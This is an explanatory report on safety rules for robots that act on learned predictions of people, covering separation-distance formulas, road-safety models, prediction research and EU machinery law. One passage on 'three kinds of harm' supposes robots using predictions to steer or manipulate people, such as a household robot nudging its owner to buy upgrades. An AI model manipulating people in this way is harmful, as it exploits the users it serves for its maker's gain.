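# Governing robots that act on their own predictions of people and other machines

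## What changes when a robot acts on its own predictions

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives the physical world and acts in it through a body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a self-driving car. For most of the history of industrial robotics, an engineer wrote out a sequence of movements and the robot repeated it, so whoever was responsible for safety could read the sequence beforehand and arrange the workplace around it. Robot makers are now replacing the written sequence with neural networks that work out the movements as the robot operates. Some researchers add behaviour prediction, an estimate of what a nearby person or machine will do next, and let the robot use it to choose its own movement. Safety law for machinery developed around the older robots, and legislators, standards bodies and courts now have to decide how much of it still works for the newer ones.

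### From a script to a loop

A welding arm on a car assembly line is a fair example of the older kind of robot. Its controller holds a list of positions and speeds and runs through it whenever a car body arrives. A fence keeps people out of reach, so the arm has no sensor for people and no model of them. A switch on the fence's gate cuts the power if someone opens it. A safety assessor needs to know how far the arm reaches, how fast it moves, how long it takes to stop and whether the gate switch works, and can learn all of this before the first shift.

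Compare a robot that meets somebody in a corridor. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) gives the details for a Hello Robot Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with a single arm that its maker built for work in homes. The robot has to reach one end of a hallway while a person walks towards it. In one of the controllers that the experimenters compared, a pass through the loop goes roughly like this:

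1. Perceive: the tracking software produces the person's position and velocity.
2. Predict: the software extends that motion forward in time and computes how probable it is that the person will pass on either side.
3. Plan: the robot takes the side that the person is less likely to choose, and the controller searches for a short stretch of movement that makes progress on that side.
4. Act: the wheels turn, the sensors take new measurements, and the pass starts again.

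The robot's path now depends on a prediction about somebody else. A different walker produces a different path, and no engineer specified either one. The prediction also affects later predictions, because the person watches the robot and adjusts, which changes the data for the next one. The experimenters used this effect deliberately. Several of their controllers score a movement more highly if it makes the robot's intention easier for the person to read, so the robot is already shaping what the person expects.

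### The Columbia experiment

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to recognise that another agent has its own view, beliefs and goals, and to predict its actions from them. Children begin to show this ability at about three. In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) asked whether a machine could achieve a simple precursor of it using only camera images.

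Their set-up had an actor and an observer. The actor was a small robot in a pen, and the engineers had programmed it by hand to head for green circles, which they called food. It had four behaviours. It could drive straight to the circle, take a bent path through one intermediate point, or zigzag through two. In the fourth, it drove straight to the circle unless a red obstacle blocked the line between them, in which case it stayed where it was.

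The observer was a neural network with about 570,000 parameters that received images from a camera above the pen. For the first three behaviours, its input was a single 64-by-64-pixel image with the first half of the robot's path drawn as a dark smear; for the fourth, it was only the opening frame. The network predicted an image of the end of the episode, with the robot's whole path drawn in and any circle it had reached removed. The engineers did not label the robot's behaviour or identify green objects as goals. They recorded 2,400 pairs of images, kept a fifth for testing, and counted a prediction as successful if it placed the robot within one robot diameter of its true position.

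The network succeeded 98.5% of the time, averaged over the four behaviours. That figure excludes the 6.65% of cases, mostly very short paths, in which the scoring software could not determine the true outcome. If all of those had been failures, the rate would have been about 92%.

A second experiment borrowed the false-belief test from child psychology, in which a child has to say where Sally will look for a ball that somebody moved while she was out of the room. The actor robot was in a pen with two green circles and a red box, and it always drove to the nearest circle it could see. When the box hid the nearer circle, the robot drove to the farther one, although the observer, looking down from above, could see both. Chen and colleagues first trained the network only on scenes in which the nearer circle was visible to the robot, and then on an even mix of scenes in which it was visible and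 scenes in which it was hidden.

| Training scenes | Success where the nearer circle was visible | Success where the box hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible only | 97.3% | 56.8% |
| Half visible, half hidden | 98.2% | 100% |

The top row matters more for safety than the headline figure. Only the position of a box changed, while the network, the robot and the pen stayed the same. An assessor who had tested the first network only on open scenes would have recorded 97% and had no reason to suspect a fault. The bottom row is encouraging because a better mix of examples removed the fault completely, but the engineers could supply that mix only because they knew which situation was missing.

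The experiment was also a very easy case. The actor's behaviour was simple and hard-coded, and the observer had a full view from overhead, which a robot in a kitchen does not have. When the team rebuilt the pen in simulation and altered it, the network coped with objects of a different size, did worse when they shifted the colours by 40%, and broke down at 60%. When it had only the opening frame and several futures were possible, it often drew a blur, which grew sharper as more frames came in. A blur is a reasonable way to show uncertainty in a picture, but a robot that has to move must choose a specific movement. The observer never had to move, so the experiment covers perception and prediction but not planning or action.

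It is an open question whether any of this counts as theory of mind. Chen and colleagues call it a possible precursor and concede that no test can prove whether an observer models the actor or only appears to. Safety rules can mostly ignore that question and focus on whether the predictions are right, for example when a robot slows down because its network predicts that someone will cross its path.

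*Robot Displays a Glimmer of Empathy to a Partner Robot* (Evarts, 2021), Columbia's press release on the result, quotes Hod Lipson, who leads the laboratory. He said that robots "aren't going to remain passive instruction-following machines for long", and five years later that prediction has largely come true. He also acknowledged that robots able to anticipate how people think might learn to manipulate those thoughts. He hoped "that policymakers can help keep this kind of technology in check", but proposed no particular rule.

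### What robots can do now

Vision-language-action models have moved robots away from scripts. These neural networks turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. *HWAM* (2026) traces them from RT-2, a 2023 model that applied knowledge from images and text to robot control, to NVIDIA's GR00T models for humanoids and Physical Intelligence's π series.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the latest of that series runs. The movement network takes in pictures from up to four cameras, with a few seconds of history, along with the robot's joint positions and the instruction. It outputs a "chunk" of 50 small movement steps, or one second of motion on most of the robots in the tests. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these steps before switching to a new chunk. A higher-level planning network breaks "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge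 door". An image generator can also give the movement network a target picture of what the scene should look like shortly afterwards, which it renews at least every four seconds.

In the company's own tests, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data. It also folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which the company had no laundry data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts by remote control.

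Other results are less consistent. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, which can control a whole humanoid body. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives DeepMind's own success rates on a humanoid called Apollo, which were 68.4% for picking objects up from a table, 45.7% for picking them up from the floor, 92% for unscrewing a light bulb and 36% for screwing one in. DeepMind released a successor in November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, with gains in dexterity, reliability and safety.

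Independent testing found even worse results. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the two best entries in a 2025 contest on simulated household chores. On 20 chores of moderate difficulty, the entries averaged 0.26 and 0.19, where 1 means that the robot reached every sub-goal. Eight robotics experts reviewed 500 recordings of the winner. Besides more ordinary failures to grasp things, they saw the robot put a shoe in the fridge and a chicken on the shoe rack. Each entry also dropped or mishandled something at least once on most of the 20 chores, which the contest's usual score ignores because it counts only where the objects end up. These were simulations, and the entries built on a model two versions older than π0.7. Even so, it is fair to say that state-of-the-art robots often fail in unfamiliar homes and occasionally do something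 bizarre.

None of this yet involves much prediction of people. The loop that Ai and colleagues describe has no separate component for predicting what people in the room will do next. According to Infobae's *Google presenta una IA para que robots humanoides aprendan a dominar todo* (2026), Gemini's planning model has become better at the simpler task of detecting people nearby, so that the robot halts when someone comes too close.

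Most forecasts of human movement come from a related line of research. *Human Motion Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) compares three forecasting methods for a robot arm that shares a workspace with a person. One sorts movements into clusters and returns several possible continuations, each with a probability; the other two are neural networks. In preliminary simulations, the arm planned paths that kept clear of the person. The researchers have not yet tested this on a real arm or had the arm weigh several forecasts by how likely they are. So machines that combine a learned model of movement with a learned model of people remain largely confined to laboratories, except for automated cars, which must predict other road users to drive in traffic.

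Humanoid robots are already being made in large numbers. Zhang (2026), in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*, reports figures from Wei Wei, an official at China's industry ministry: more than 40,000 humanoids by the end of June 2026, in more than 400 models, and over 100,000 expected for the full year. The ministry is running trials in more than 300 kinds of setting, including household services. An industry report summarised in Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) puts China's share of world shipments in the first half of the year at 97%. Both sources have an interest in large numbers, and neither gives the number of robots that run on learned models rather than scripts or remote control. But a maker can often install a new model in an existing robot with a software update, so the number of robots gives some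 idea of how quickly robots that act on their own predictions could spread once the software is good enough.

### Three assumptions behind the older rules

The people who wrote safety rules for fenced robot arms could rely on certain assumptions. Robots that act on their own predictions undermine those assumptions to different degrees.

*A maker can no longer list the machine's behaviour before selling it.* The welding arm's program serves as that list, but π0.7 has none, and its own developers have trouble saying where one would end. Ai and colleagues write that the breadth of their training data makes it hard to quantify how novel a test instruction is. An outside assessor is in a worse position. The assessor could run the machine and record what it does, but the results may not repeat. When Rasouli and colleagues reran the winning contest entry from its published files and settings, their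 scores differed from the official ones by more than 27% on three tasks. They suspect that tiny changes in lighting and shadow inside the simulator caused the difference. Inspecting the training data is not enough either, because unsafe actions were rare in the data but frequent when the robot ran.

*A person no longer gives each command.* In the π0.7 system, someone still says "clean the kitchen", but the planning network writes the dozens of smaller commands that follow, and nobody reads them before the arm moves. A person can also coach the robot aloud through a new task, step by step, and the company can then train the planning network on that coaching so that the robot does the task alone. If a rule requires identifying the operator who ordered a particular movement, there will often be only a person who stated a goal.

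Stopping a robot is not always safe. A fenced arm stays still when its power is cut, and so, more or less, does a wheeled robot in a hallway. But a humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto the person whose approach caused the stop. The International Organization for Standardization has a separate draft standard for robots that must constantly adjust to stay upright. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for checking deployed robots against safety rules, lists this draft under the term "dynamically stable mobile robots". Prediction adds a difficulty unrelated to balance, because people also predict what robots will do. Someone walking close behind a robot that has moved steadily for a minute does not expect it to freeze.

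### Three kinds of harm

A robot that acts on predictions can do harm because the prediction is wrong, because the prediction is right and the robot uses it to steer people, or because several such machines react to one another. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

The familiar worry is that the robot will predict wrongly. A warehouse robot might predict that a worker will walk on past a shelf, and be in her way when she turns back for a box she forgot. If predictions can only make the robot slower or more distant than a fixed rule would, an error wastes time, but if they let it pass closer or move faster, an error can injure someone. Much of the commercial attraction lies in moving closer and faster, and the research on robot arms offers efficiency together with safety. Distances that assume the worst a person could do give up that efficiency, so makers who trust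 their predictions will press for smaller ones. The Columbia figures are a reason for caution. The network's errors were concentrated in one type of scene, where it was wrong more than 40% of the time, and the average over open scenes did not reveal this.

Steering is the harm that Lipson had in mind, and it gets worse as predictions get better. A machine that can estimate how a person will respond to each of its possible actions can choose one that produces a particular response. Some of this influence is harmless or even considerate, as when the hallway robot helps the walker by making its intention obvious. Robots can also influence people to reveal information, as in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), and people might object to this when they are competing with the robot. A household robot could use the same ability to get its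 owner to buy an upgrade or keep talking, if its maker earns money from either. Accuracy tests can't separate considerate influence from manipulation, because the robot that steers people most effectively may well be the one that predicts them best. That distinction is a matter for rules about the purpose and effect of the influence.

Interaction between predicting machines is the least studied of the three. Chen and colleagues studied one observer and one actor, and remarked that two agents modelling each other at the same time run into an "infinite regress", because each one's forecast depends on the other's forecast of it. The hallway rule can produce a small version of this. If two robots in the corridor are both drifting towards the north wall, and each takes the side that the other seems less likely to choose, both swerve south. Each then predicts that the other will keep to the south,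 and both swerve back. People get stuck in the same way and resolve it with a glance or a laugh. Robots of the same make can exchange their plans directly, and Herald Business' *Google launches Gemini Robotics 2, enabling robots to tie trash bags* reports that DeepMind's planning model lets several robots share information and work together. Robots from rival companies may have no way to do this.

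In August 2024, The Verge and other outlets reported that Waymo's robotaxis were setting off one another's horns in a San Francisco parking lot. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, had programmed the cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them. This worked as intended in city traffic. When dozens of the cars returned to the lot at night and backed in and out of their spaces, however, they honked at one another, sometimes at four in the morning, until neighbours complained and Waymo changed the software. Nobody was hurt, and the horn rule was closer to a reflex than to a prediction of what another driver would do. But each car was working as designed, and any one of them would have passed a test among human drivers.

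## Safety distances and what a robot may assume about people

The oldest way to govern a robot's predictions is to set a rule for what the robot may assume. Because a safety engineer cannot know whether a worker will step towards a moving arm, the engineer can assume a step at walking pace and keep the arm far enough away to stop before the worker reaches it. The prediction is then a single number, the walking speed, which an assessor can look up, dispute and check. Industrial robot standards treat people on foot this way, and car industry engineers have worked out a similar rule for the vehicle ahead.

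### Speed and separation monitoring

The industrial method goes by the name of speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the gap between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before the gap shrinks below a required distance. An early description from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the purpose as preventing contact between a moving robot and a person; other methods allow contact and limit its force. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the details in 2016, in a technical specification with the number ISO/TS 15066. The required distance is a sum:

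required distance = person's travel + robot's travel while it reacts + robot's stopping distance + margins

The person may keep walking until the robot has stopped, so the distance she covers is her speed multiplied by the sum of the reaction time and the stopping time. The margins cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and how far somebody can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects them.

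An example arm moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s, and then needs another 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop, with margins of 0.2 m. The specification's usual assumed speed for a person is 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Person may walk | Person stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m | 0 m |
| Robot's travel while it reacts | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
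| Robot's stopping distance | measured | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margins | measured | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Required distance | sum | 1.09 m | 0.45 m |

The assumption about how the person moves accounts for more than half of the 1.09 m. An arm that is allowed to assume she stands still can work at less than half the distance, which is worth money on a crowded factory floor. But if the arm comes within 0.45 m and she then walks into its path at 1.6 m/s, they collide less than 0.2 s later, while the arm is still moving at about 0.7 m/s.

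Bricher and Müller (2025) explain in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* that the figure of 1.6 m/s for a person's speed applies where no sensor monitors that speed, and that it rises to 2.0 m/s at distances under half a metre. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) quotes the same two speeds from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safety sensors, which uses 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a reaching arm.

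Anyone can check a safety distance calculation by hand, which is not possible with the 570,000 parameters of the network in the Columbia experiment. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 m for the UR10e, an arm that can move at 5 m/s, before adding the margins that depend on the sensor. The inputs include a stopping time of 0.1 s and a stopping distance of 50 mm, which are inconsistent. An arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s over 0.1 s travels 250 mm, which would bring the total to about 0.44 m.

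Many factories simplify the method further. They often do not monitor the person's speed, as *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes, and divide the floor into a green zone where the robot runs at full speed, a yellow zone where it slows and a red zone where it stops. The installations in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) use a laser scanner and increase the robot's speed in a straight line with the person's distance, from zero at the edge of the inner zone to full speed at the edge of the outer one. If those edges lie at 1.1 m and 2.1 m, a robot with a person 1.6 m away runs at half speed. The engineers did not need a more elaborate curve for these installations, and a safety assessor can follow the straight line during acceptance testing.

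ISO (2025) has since moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into the second part of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. The method for calculating the separation distance is now in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to follow the annex too. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the new edition with the 2011 edition and found that it has dropped the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, and the application includes the workpiece, the task program and the surrounding machines, because an arm that is safe while it hands over a paper box may not be safe with a knife.

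The new edition covers workplaces where public access is barred or restricted and the people near the robot are working adults. Hartmann and colleagues list what falls outside it, including medical robots, service robots that deal with the public and consumer products for the home. The distance formula is therefore of limited use for household robots, because even a "worst case" of 1.6 m/s is an assumption about who is in the room. A child running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in the 0.4 s of the example, so the arm would need a distance of 1.65 m. The formula still works in a home, but somebody would have to choose a new speed for it.

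### A following distance for cars

Cars in traffic cannot keep far enough apart to be safe from everything other drivers might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) illustrates this with a car in the middle of a highway, surrounded by other cars. Whatever the car does, it cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and the only way to avoid the situation is to stay in the parking lot. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They based their answer on the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others. A careful driver makes reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do, rather than preparing for every possible action.

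Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns those assumptions into formulas. The simplest one gives the minimum gap between a car and the car in front of it when both travel in the same direction:

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols stand for the following:

- d is the minimum gap, from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car.
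- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the response time of the rear car.
- a is the greatest acceleration of the rear car during that response time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car applies afterwards.
- b_max is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, assuming, pessimistically, that it is speeding up. The third is the rear car's braking distance. The last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the required gap because the front car keeps moving while it brakes.

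Consider two cars, both travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 1 s and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The required gap is 21.5 + 66.1 − 25, or 62.6 m. If the rear car may assume that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the gap falls by about 8 m, to 54.3 m. If that assumption is wrong and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 29 km/h in the worst case the formula allows for.

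Once the gap falls below d, the rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that does this never hits the one in front. The car starts from a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required response restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision, so the same argument applies the next time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalized the rule in a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and proved that no collision occurs along the lane. It then generated code that preserves this property, so that the rule can run in a simulator.

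Both proofs hold only while the front car stays within its assumed limit, and the rear car cannot determine the true limit. Setting b_max very high makes the model safer but the driving more cautious. At the extreme, the rear car must treat every car in front as already stopped, which requires a gap of 87.6 m in the example and, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, prevents a normal flow of traffic. They conclude that regulators should set the values, because they define what any driver, human or robotic, may assume about others. They would allow different values for robotic cars, which usually respond faster than people, and for ice or snow.

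Like the factory rule, this approach does not predict what will happen. The engineer specifies a range of behavior for the front car, and the proof shows that the gap is sufficient for anything within that range, whether the car brakes gently, brakes hard or carries on.

### Who chooses the numbers on the road

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, has a standard based on the idea that a car should declare its assumptions. According to an IEEE white paper, human drivers use daily experience to form expectations of other road users, and automated vehicles need such expectations too. The standard, IEEE 2846, dates from 2022, and IEEE approved an amendment in 2025. For a set of driving scenarios, it defines the minimum assumptions that a safety model must include about the "reasonably foreseeable behaviour" of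 other road users, meaning the range of human actions that a designer has to expect and allow for. A developer who follows the standard must therefore state what the software assumes about the braking of the car in front.

The standard names the quantities but does not set their values. Its companion, the recommended practice IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes how to find reasonable values for a given scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds and check them against the safety model's output. To find such values, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) followed the standard's method to extract the behaviour of other road users from driving data and expressed it as limits on movement.

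However, data alone can't determine how much braking to allow for. Recordings may not capture the hardest braking that can occur, and a developer still has to decide whether to allow for the hardest recorded value, a harder one, or a milder one that 99 drivers in 100 never exceed. This is a judgement about acceptable risk, and for now developers largely make it themselves, although they also benefit from smaller gaps and less hesitant cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted public authorities to make it. IEEE 2846 is a step in that direction because it gives an authority a list of numbers to ask developers for. It does not certify the numbers they provide, and IEEE's working group states that compliance with the companion practice does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

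### Predicting where somebody is going

A fixed limit does not use any of the information in a person's movements. Someone who has walked steadily towards a door for three seconds will probably continue, and a robot that predicts this can pass behind her without stopping. The usual prediction method is Bayesian updating, in which the robot starts with a probability for each goal the person might have and revises these probabilities after every step it observes.

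Suppose a worker may be heading for a workbench or a door, and the robot starts at even odds. Her first step is three times as likely if she is going to the workbench, so the odds move to three to one, or 75%. Her second step is also three times as likely if she is going there, so the odds move to nine to one. The robot then assigns a 90% probability to the workbench and plans a path on the other side.

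But the 90% holds only if the worker is heading for one of the goals on the list. If she is going to a first-aid cabinet that nobody entered in the software, and it is in roughly the same direction as the workbench, the calculation still produces 90%. The percentage can even rise as her behaviour fits the listed goals less well. A sharp turn, for example, might have a probability of 1% if she is heading for the workbench and 0.1% if she is heading for the door. The turn is a strong sign that she is heading for neither, yet it multiplies the odds of the workbench over the door by ten, because the calculation considers no other goals. Omissions like this can be fatal. The software in the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 did not allow for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

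Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, propose a remedy that does not require a complete list. They start from a common model in which people usually choose the movement that best serves their goal. The probability of a movement is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q measures how well the movement serves the goal and β (beta) is zero or greater. If β is zero, every movement is equally likely, and if it is very large, the person almost always makes the best one. Fisac and colleagues use β to measure how far the robot should trust this model, although other researchers had used it to describe how rational the person is. The robot continually estimates β from what the person does.

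Suppose that a person can step straight towards her goal, to the left or to the right. Under a high β the model gives these steps probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and under a low β it gives 40%, 30% and 30%. The robot starts by treating the two values of β as equally likely, so its forecast is 60% straight ahead and 20% to each side. The person then takes two steps to the left. Each is three times as likely under the low β, so the robot now gives a probability of 90% to the low β, under which its model should be trusted less. Its forecast for the next step becomes 44% straight ahead and 28% to each side. The arithmetic is the same as in the workbench example, but here the unexpected steps make the forecast wider. The robot can therefore respond by keeping farther away, even without information about the first-aid cabinet.

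To test this, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three set-ups and replayed them in a simulation where a quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) had to cross the same space. They compared a robot that kept updating its confidence with two whose confidence stayed fixed, one high and one low.

In the first set-up, people walked straight to a goal on the robot's list, and all three versions did about equally well. In the second, people had to walk round a coffee spill that was not in the robot's model. The updating robot almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while the other two came closer to the person. In the third, people walked to two goals on the robot's list and then to one that was missing from it. The three versions kept similar distances, but the updating robot finished several seconds faster.

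These were easy conditions. The drone's top speed was 0.25 m/s in each direction, a motion-capture system supplied the person's position, and a recorded walker cannot swerve in response to a drone. The team also flew a small real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration. The way the software computes risk matters more to a regulator. It rejects any point on a path where the probability of a collision is above 1%, and takes the highest value at any single moment as the risk of the whole path. A path with ten moments at 1% each therefore counts as a 1% risk, although the true figure could be as high as 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this method tends to underestimate risk and rely on the robot's constant replanning to compensate. But replanning takes time, and so does lowering the robot's confidence in its forecast, which begins only after the person has done something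 unexpected. As a result, a sudden lunge towards the robot is over before the forecast has widened.

Later work has mostly made the method faster. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, note that earlier real-world demonstrations involved at most two people, and that the robot had to move slowly because the predictions took so long. Their software simulates many walkers starting from the person's current position. It draws a goal and a value of β for each walker from its current probability estimates, and the walkers' final positions form the forecast. A graphics processor moves all the walkers at once, so the software can make 125 forecasts a second, 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. Lu and colleagues also report a demonstration with a real robot among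 several people heading for different places. The method needs no training data, but it still needs a list of possible goals.

### The robot that cannot move

Speed and separation monitoring covers only the time the robot needs to stop, which was 0.4 s in the example of the arm. A robot crossing a station hall has to plan several seconds ahead. In the worst case, someone walking at 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 8 m after five seconds, a circle of about 200 square metres. If the robot may not plan a path through any place where a person might be, a handful of people is enough to leave it with no path. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

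Even a robot that creeps forward, and so can stop almost at once, needs about 0.4 m of clearance, given a reaction time of 0.1 s, margins of 0.2 m and the higher human speed that applies close to the robot. People on a busy platform stand closer together than that. Fisac and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off between safety and "liveness", the ability to get anything done. Similarly, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that changes lane only when nobody else would have to adjust may wait for ever, blocking traffic and confusing the drivers around it.

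People get through crowds because other people make way. Perhaps the most consequential assumption a robot can make is that people will make way for it too, and researchers have taken opposite positions on this. The drone in the 2018 experiment expected no reaction from the person, which is cautious but rules out any gap that would have opened as it approached. Lu and colleagues mention other models in which everybody cooperates to avoid a collision, but object that people may not follow such rules. A robot that relies on cooperation will get through the crowd, but it will put at risk anyone who doesn't step aside, such as someone who is blind or looking at a phone.

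Predictions with probabilities offer a middle course, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Fisac and colleagues leave this to the designers or operators and use 1% themselves. In Lu and colleagues' worked example, the route planner heavily penalizes a path only where the probability of a collision reaches 10%. Neither figure is a recommendation for a commercial product, and replanning should keep the actual collision rate well below the threshold. Still, if a warehouse robot passed people a thousand times a day and the real risk each time was 1%, it would cause an average of ten collisions a day.

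Fixed limits and forecasts also offer different kinds of assurance. Fisac and colleagues attach a "safety certificate" to their plans. It includes a worst-case limit on how far the drone can stray from its planned path, but the part about the person is a probability that is only as good as the model that produced it. Fixed limits can fail too, when somebody runs or brakes unusually hard, but an investigator can then identify the wrong number and an authority can change it. After a failed forecast, it may be unclear whether the list of goals, the model of walking, the threshold or bad luck was to blame.

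### May a prediction shorten the distance?

The industrial formula can use better information about people. Its first term uses the person's speed over the next few moments, and the fixed 1.6 m/s applies where no sensor monitors that speed. If an installation reliably measures a worker approaching at 0.8 m/s and is allowed to use that figure, the required distance in the first example falls from 1.09 m to 0.77 m. The shorter distance still depends on a small prediction that she won't speed up during the next 0.4 s.

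In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual software stops robots needlessly because it assumes that a person's velocity stays constant. Their controller also uses the person's measured acceleration to calculate how close she and the robot would come if the robot began a worst-case stop, and it rules out any command that would bring them too close. A worker who approaches at 1.6 m/s but is slowing by 2 m/s² covers 0.48 m in 0.4 s instead of 0.64 m, so the robot could keep moving a little longer. If she instead keeps walking at 1.6 m/s, she ends up 16 cm closer to the robot than calculated. They present the method as complying with ISO 10218, but it only extrapolates from measurements and does not learn where people tend to go.

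The obstacle for learned software is reliability. Software that sets a safety distance is part of a safety function, and standards for such functions require evidence about faults and worst-case delays as well as average accuracy. Bricher and Müller used neural networks on camera images to locate a worker's body, and in some versions individual body parts, near a KUKA arm in a screwdriving task. Because the arm could adjust its speed to the worker's actual distance, the task took up to 15% less time than with conventional safety equipment, but they describe the result as "not a certified or deployable safety system". Their networks only detected where a person was, which is easier than predicting where the person will be.

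Under the current industrial rules, a measured speed can shorten the safety distance, but there is no established way to shorten it using a learned prediction of intent. The condition about monitoring does not settle whether a forecast could count as monitoring. Even if it could, the maker would have to show that the forecast is as dependable as any other safety function, which is hard to do for a network whose errors are concentrated in unfamiliar scenes. The road standards leave more room for prediction. Under IEEE 3321, developers are expected to update their assumptions about other road users as a scenario unfolds, and a prediction is one possible basis for an update.

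Learning can also help without being part of the safety calculation. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* uses records of where operators stand and walk to propose new zones, so the learning ends before an assessor examines them. A robot can also use predictions to choose its route while a fixed minimum distance overrides them at close range. It then moves around people more smoothly, but can't work any closer to them and still stops in a dense enough crowd.

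Even the fixed minimum depends on the robot's stopping time, a figure that is not available for some newer machines. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* tried to calculate how far from a humanoid's work area to mount a light curtain, a sensor that detects anyone who breaks a row of light beams. The robot's stopping time depended on its balancing software and on where it was in its stride. A humanoid can also walk toward the curtain while a person approaches from the other side, so the calculation has to add their speeds. The researchers limited where and how fast the robot could walk, used the longest stopping time they had measured, and declined to call the resulting distance certified.

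## European approval before sale for machines that learn

Before a robot goes on sale in the European Union, someone must declare that its stopping distances and other safety features meet the legal requirements. Usually the manufacturer makes that judgement alone. Under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, an outside organisation will also have to agree for some machines that learn. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive of 2006.

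The consolidated text of the Regulation dated 29 May 2026 includes an amendment on emergency procedures for goods that the EU needs in a crisis. That amendment does not change the rules on learning machines. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, affects those rules, but the May text does not include its changes.

Take a wheeled warehouse robot with an arm and two neural networks. A detector finds people in the camera images, and the robot slows down or stops when someone comes close. A forecaster predicts where people will walk next, and the robot uses the forecast to choose its route. The maker trained both networks before sale, and neither changes while the robot works.

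### Is it machinery?

The Regulation defines machinery, roughly, as a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a specific application and a drive system other than human or animal effort. The warehouse robot fits this definition, and would still fit if the maker delivered it without software and the customer uploaded the software later.

The law is harder to apply to a general-purpose humanoid. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, describe a "specific application" as the well-defined operations a product is designed to perform. A robot that takes spoken instructions to do whatever its owner wants has no short list of such operations, so its maker would have to write one. An assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself is only "partly completed machinery", which needs technical documents and a declaration but no conformity assessment, the procedure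 a maker uses to show that a product meets the legal requirements.

Some robots fall outside the Regulation. It does not apply to ordinary cars, to machines for military or police purposes, or to research machines for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on electrical or radio equipment covers them, and the recitals mention washing machines with Wi-Fi. A robot vacuum cleaner is probably excluded too. The text does not settle whether a humanoid robot that folds laundry is. This matters because the Regulation's requirements on autonomy would not apply to a robot that counts as a household appliance.

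### Does the learned part perform a safety function?

The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. The detector performs a safety function because the robot protects people by slowing down near them, and if the detector misses somebody, the robot does not slow down.

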